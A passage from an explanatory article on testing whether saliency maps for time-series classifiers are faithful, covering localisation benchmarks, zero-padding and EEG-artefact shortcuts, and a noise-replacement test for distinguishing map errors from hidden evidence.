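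All the other methods did worst on the two datasets with the shifted channel, where the gradient scored below chance. Xie and colleagues see this as a weakness of the methods, but the shift depended on the class, so a network could have used it to classify the signals. If it did, a faithful map would have marked the shift and lost points for it. The distractors carried no information about the class, and every method beat the random map on the datasets with distractors.

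Localisation remains useful even if one doesn't expect a map to cover the whole pattern. A map can still be faithful if it leaves out part of the pattern, but if it marks places outside the pattern, either the method is wrong or the network relies on a shortcut, meaning a clue that the researchers never intended it to use.

Early and colleagues found a shortcut this way. Their maps kept marking the start and end of the web-traffic signals, wherever the disturbance was. This happened because the networks padded both ends with zeros, which created a false signal. When the researchers padded the ends by repeating the first and last readings instead, the bias weakened.

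Real recordings contain such clues too. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal mention earlier work that used Grad-CAM to check networks that detect a loss of balance from EEGs. The networks relied on brain activity if the researchers had first cleaned the recordings, and on artefacts if they hadn't. More than 60% of deep-learning studies on EEGs skip this cleaning.

The pattern's location is rarely known in real recordings, however, so researchers often have to test maps by deleting parts of the signal instead. *CoLaX* (2026), a method for explaining time-series classifiers, still tests its explanations against known locations where they exist and by occluding the signal where they don't.

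Synthetic signals allow a direct test of whether marks outside the pattern are errors in the map or reflect evidence the network uses. After any standardisation, one can overwrite the pattern with new noise at the level of the surrounding background and classify the signals again. If accuracy falls to chance, the network had no other evidence to use, and the marks are probably errors. If accuracy stays well above chance, the network has a second source of evidence, and the marks may show where it is.
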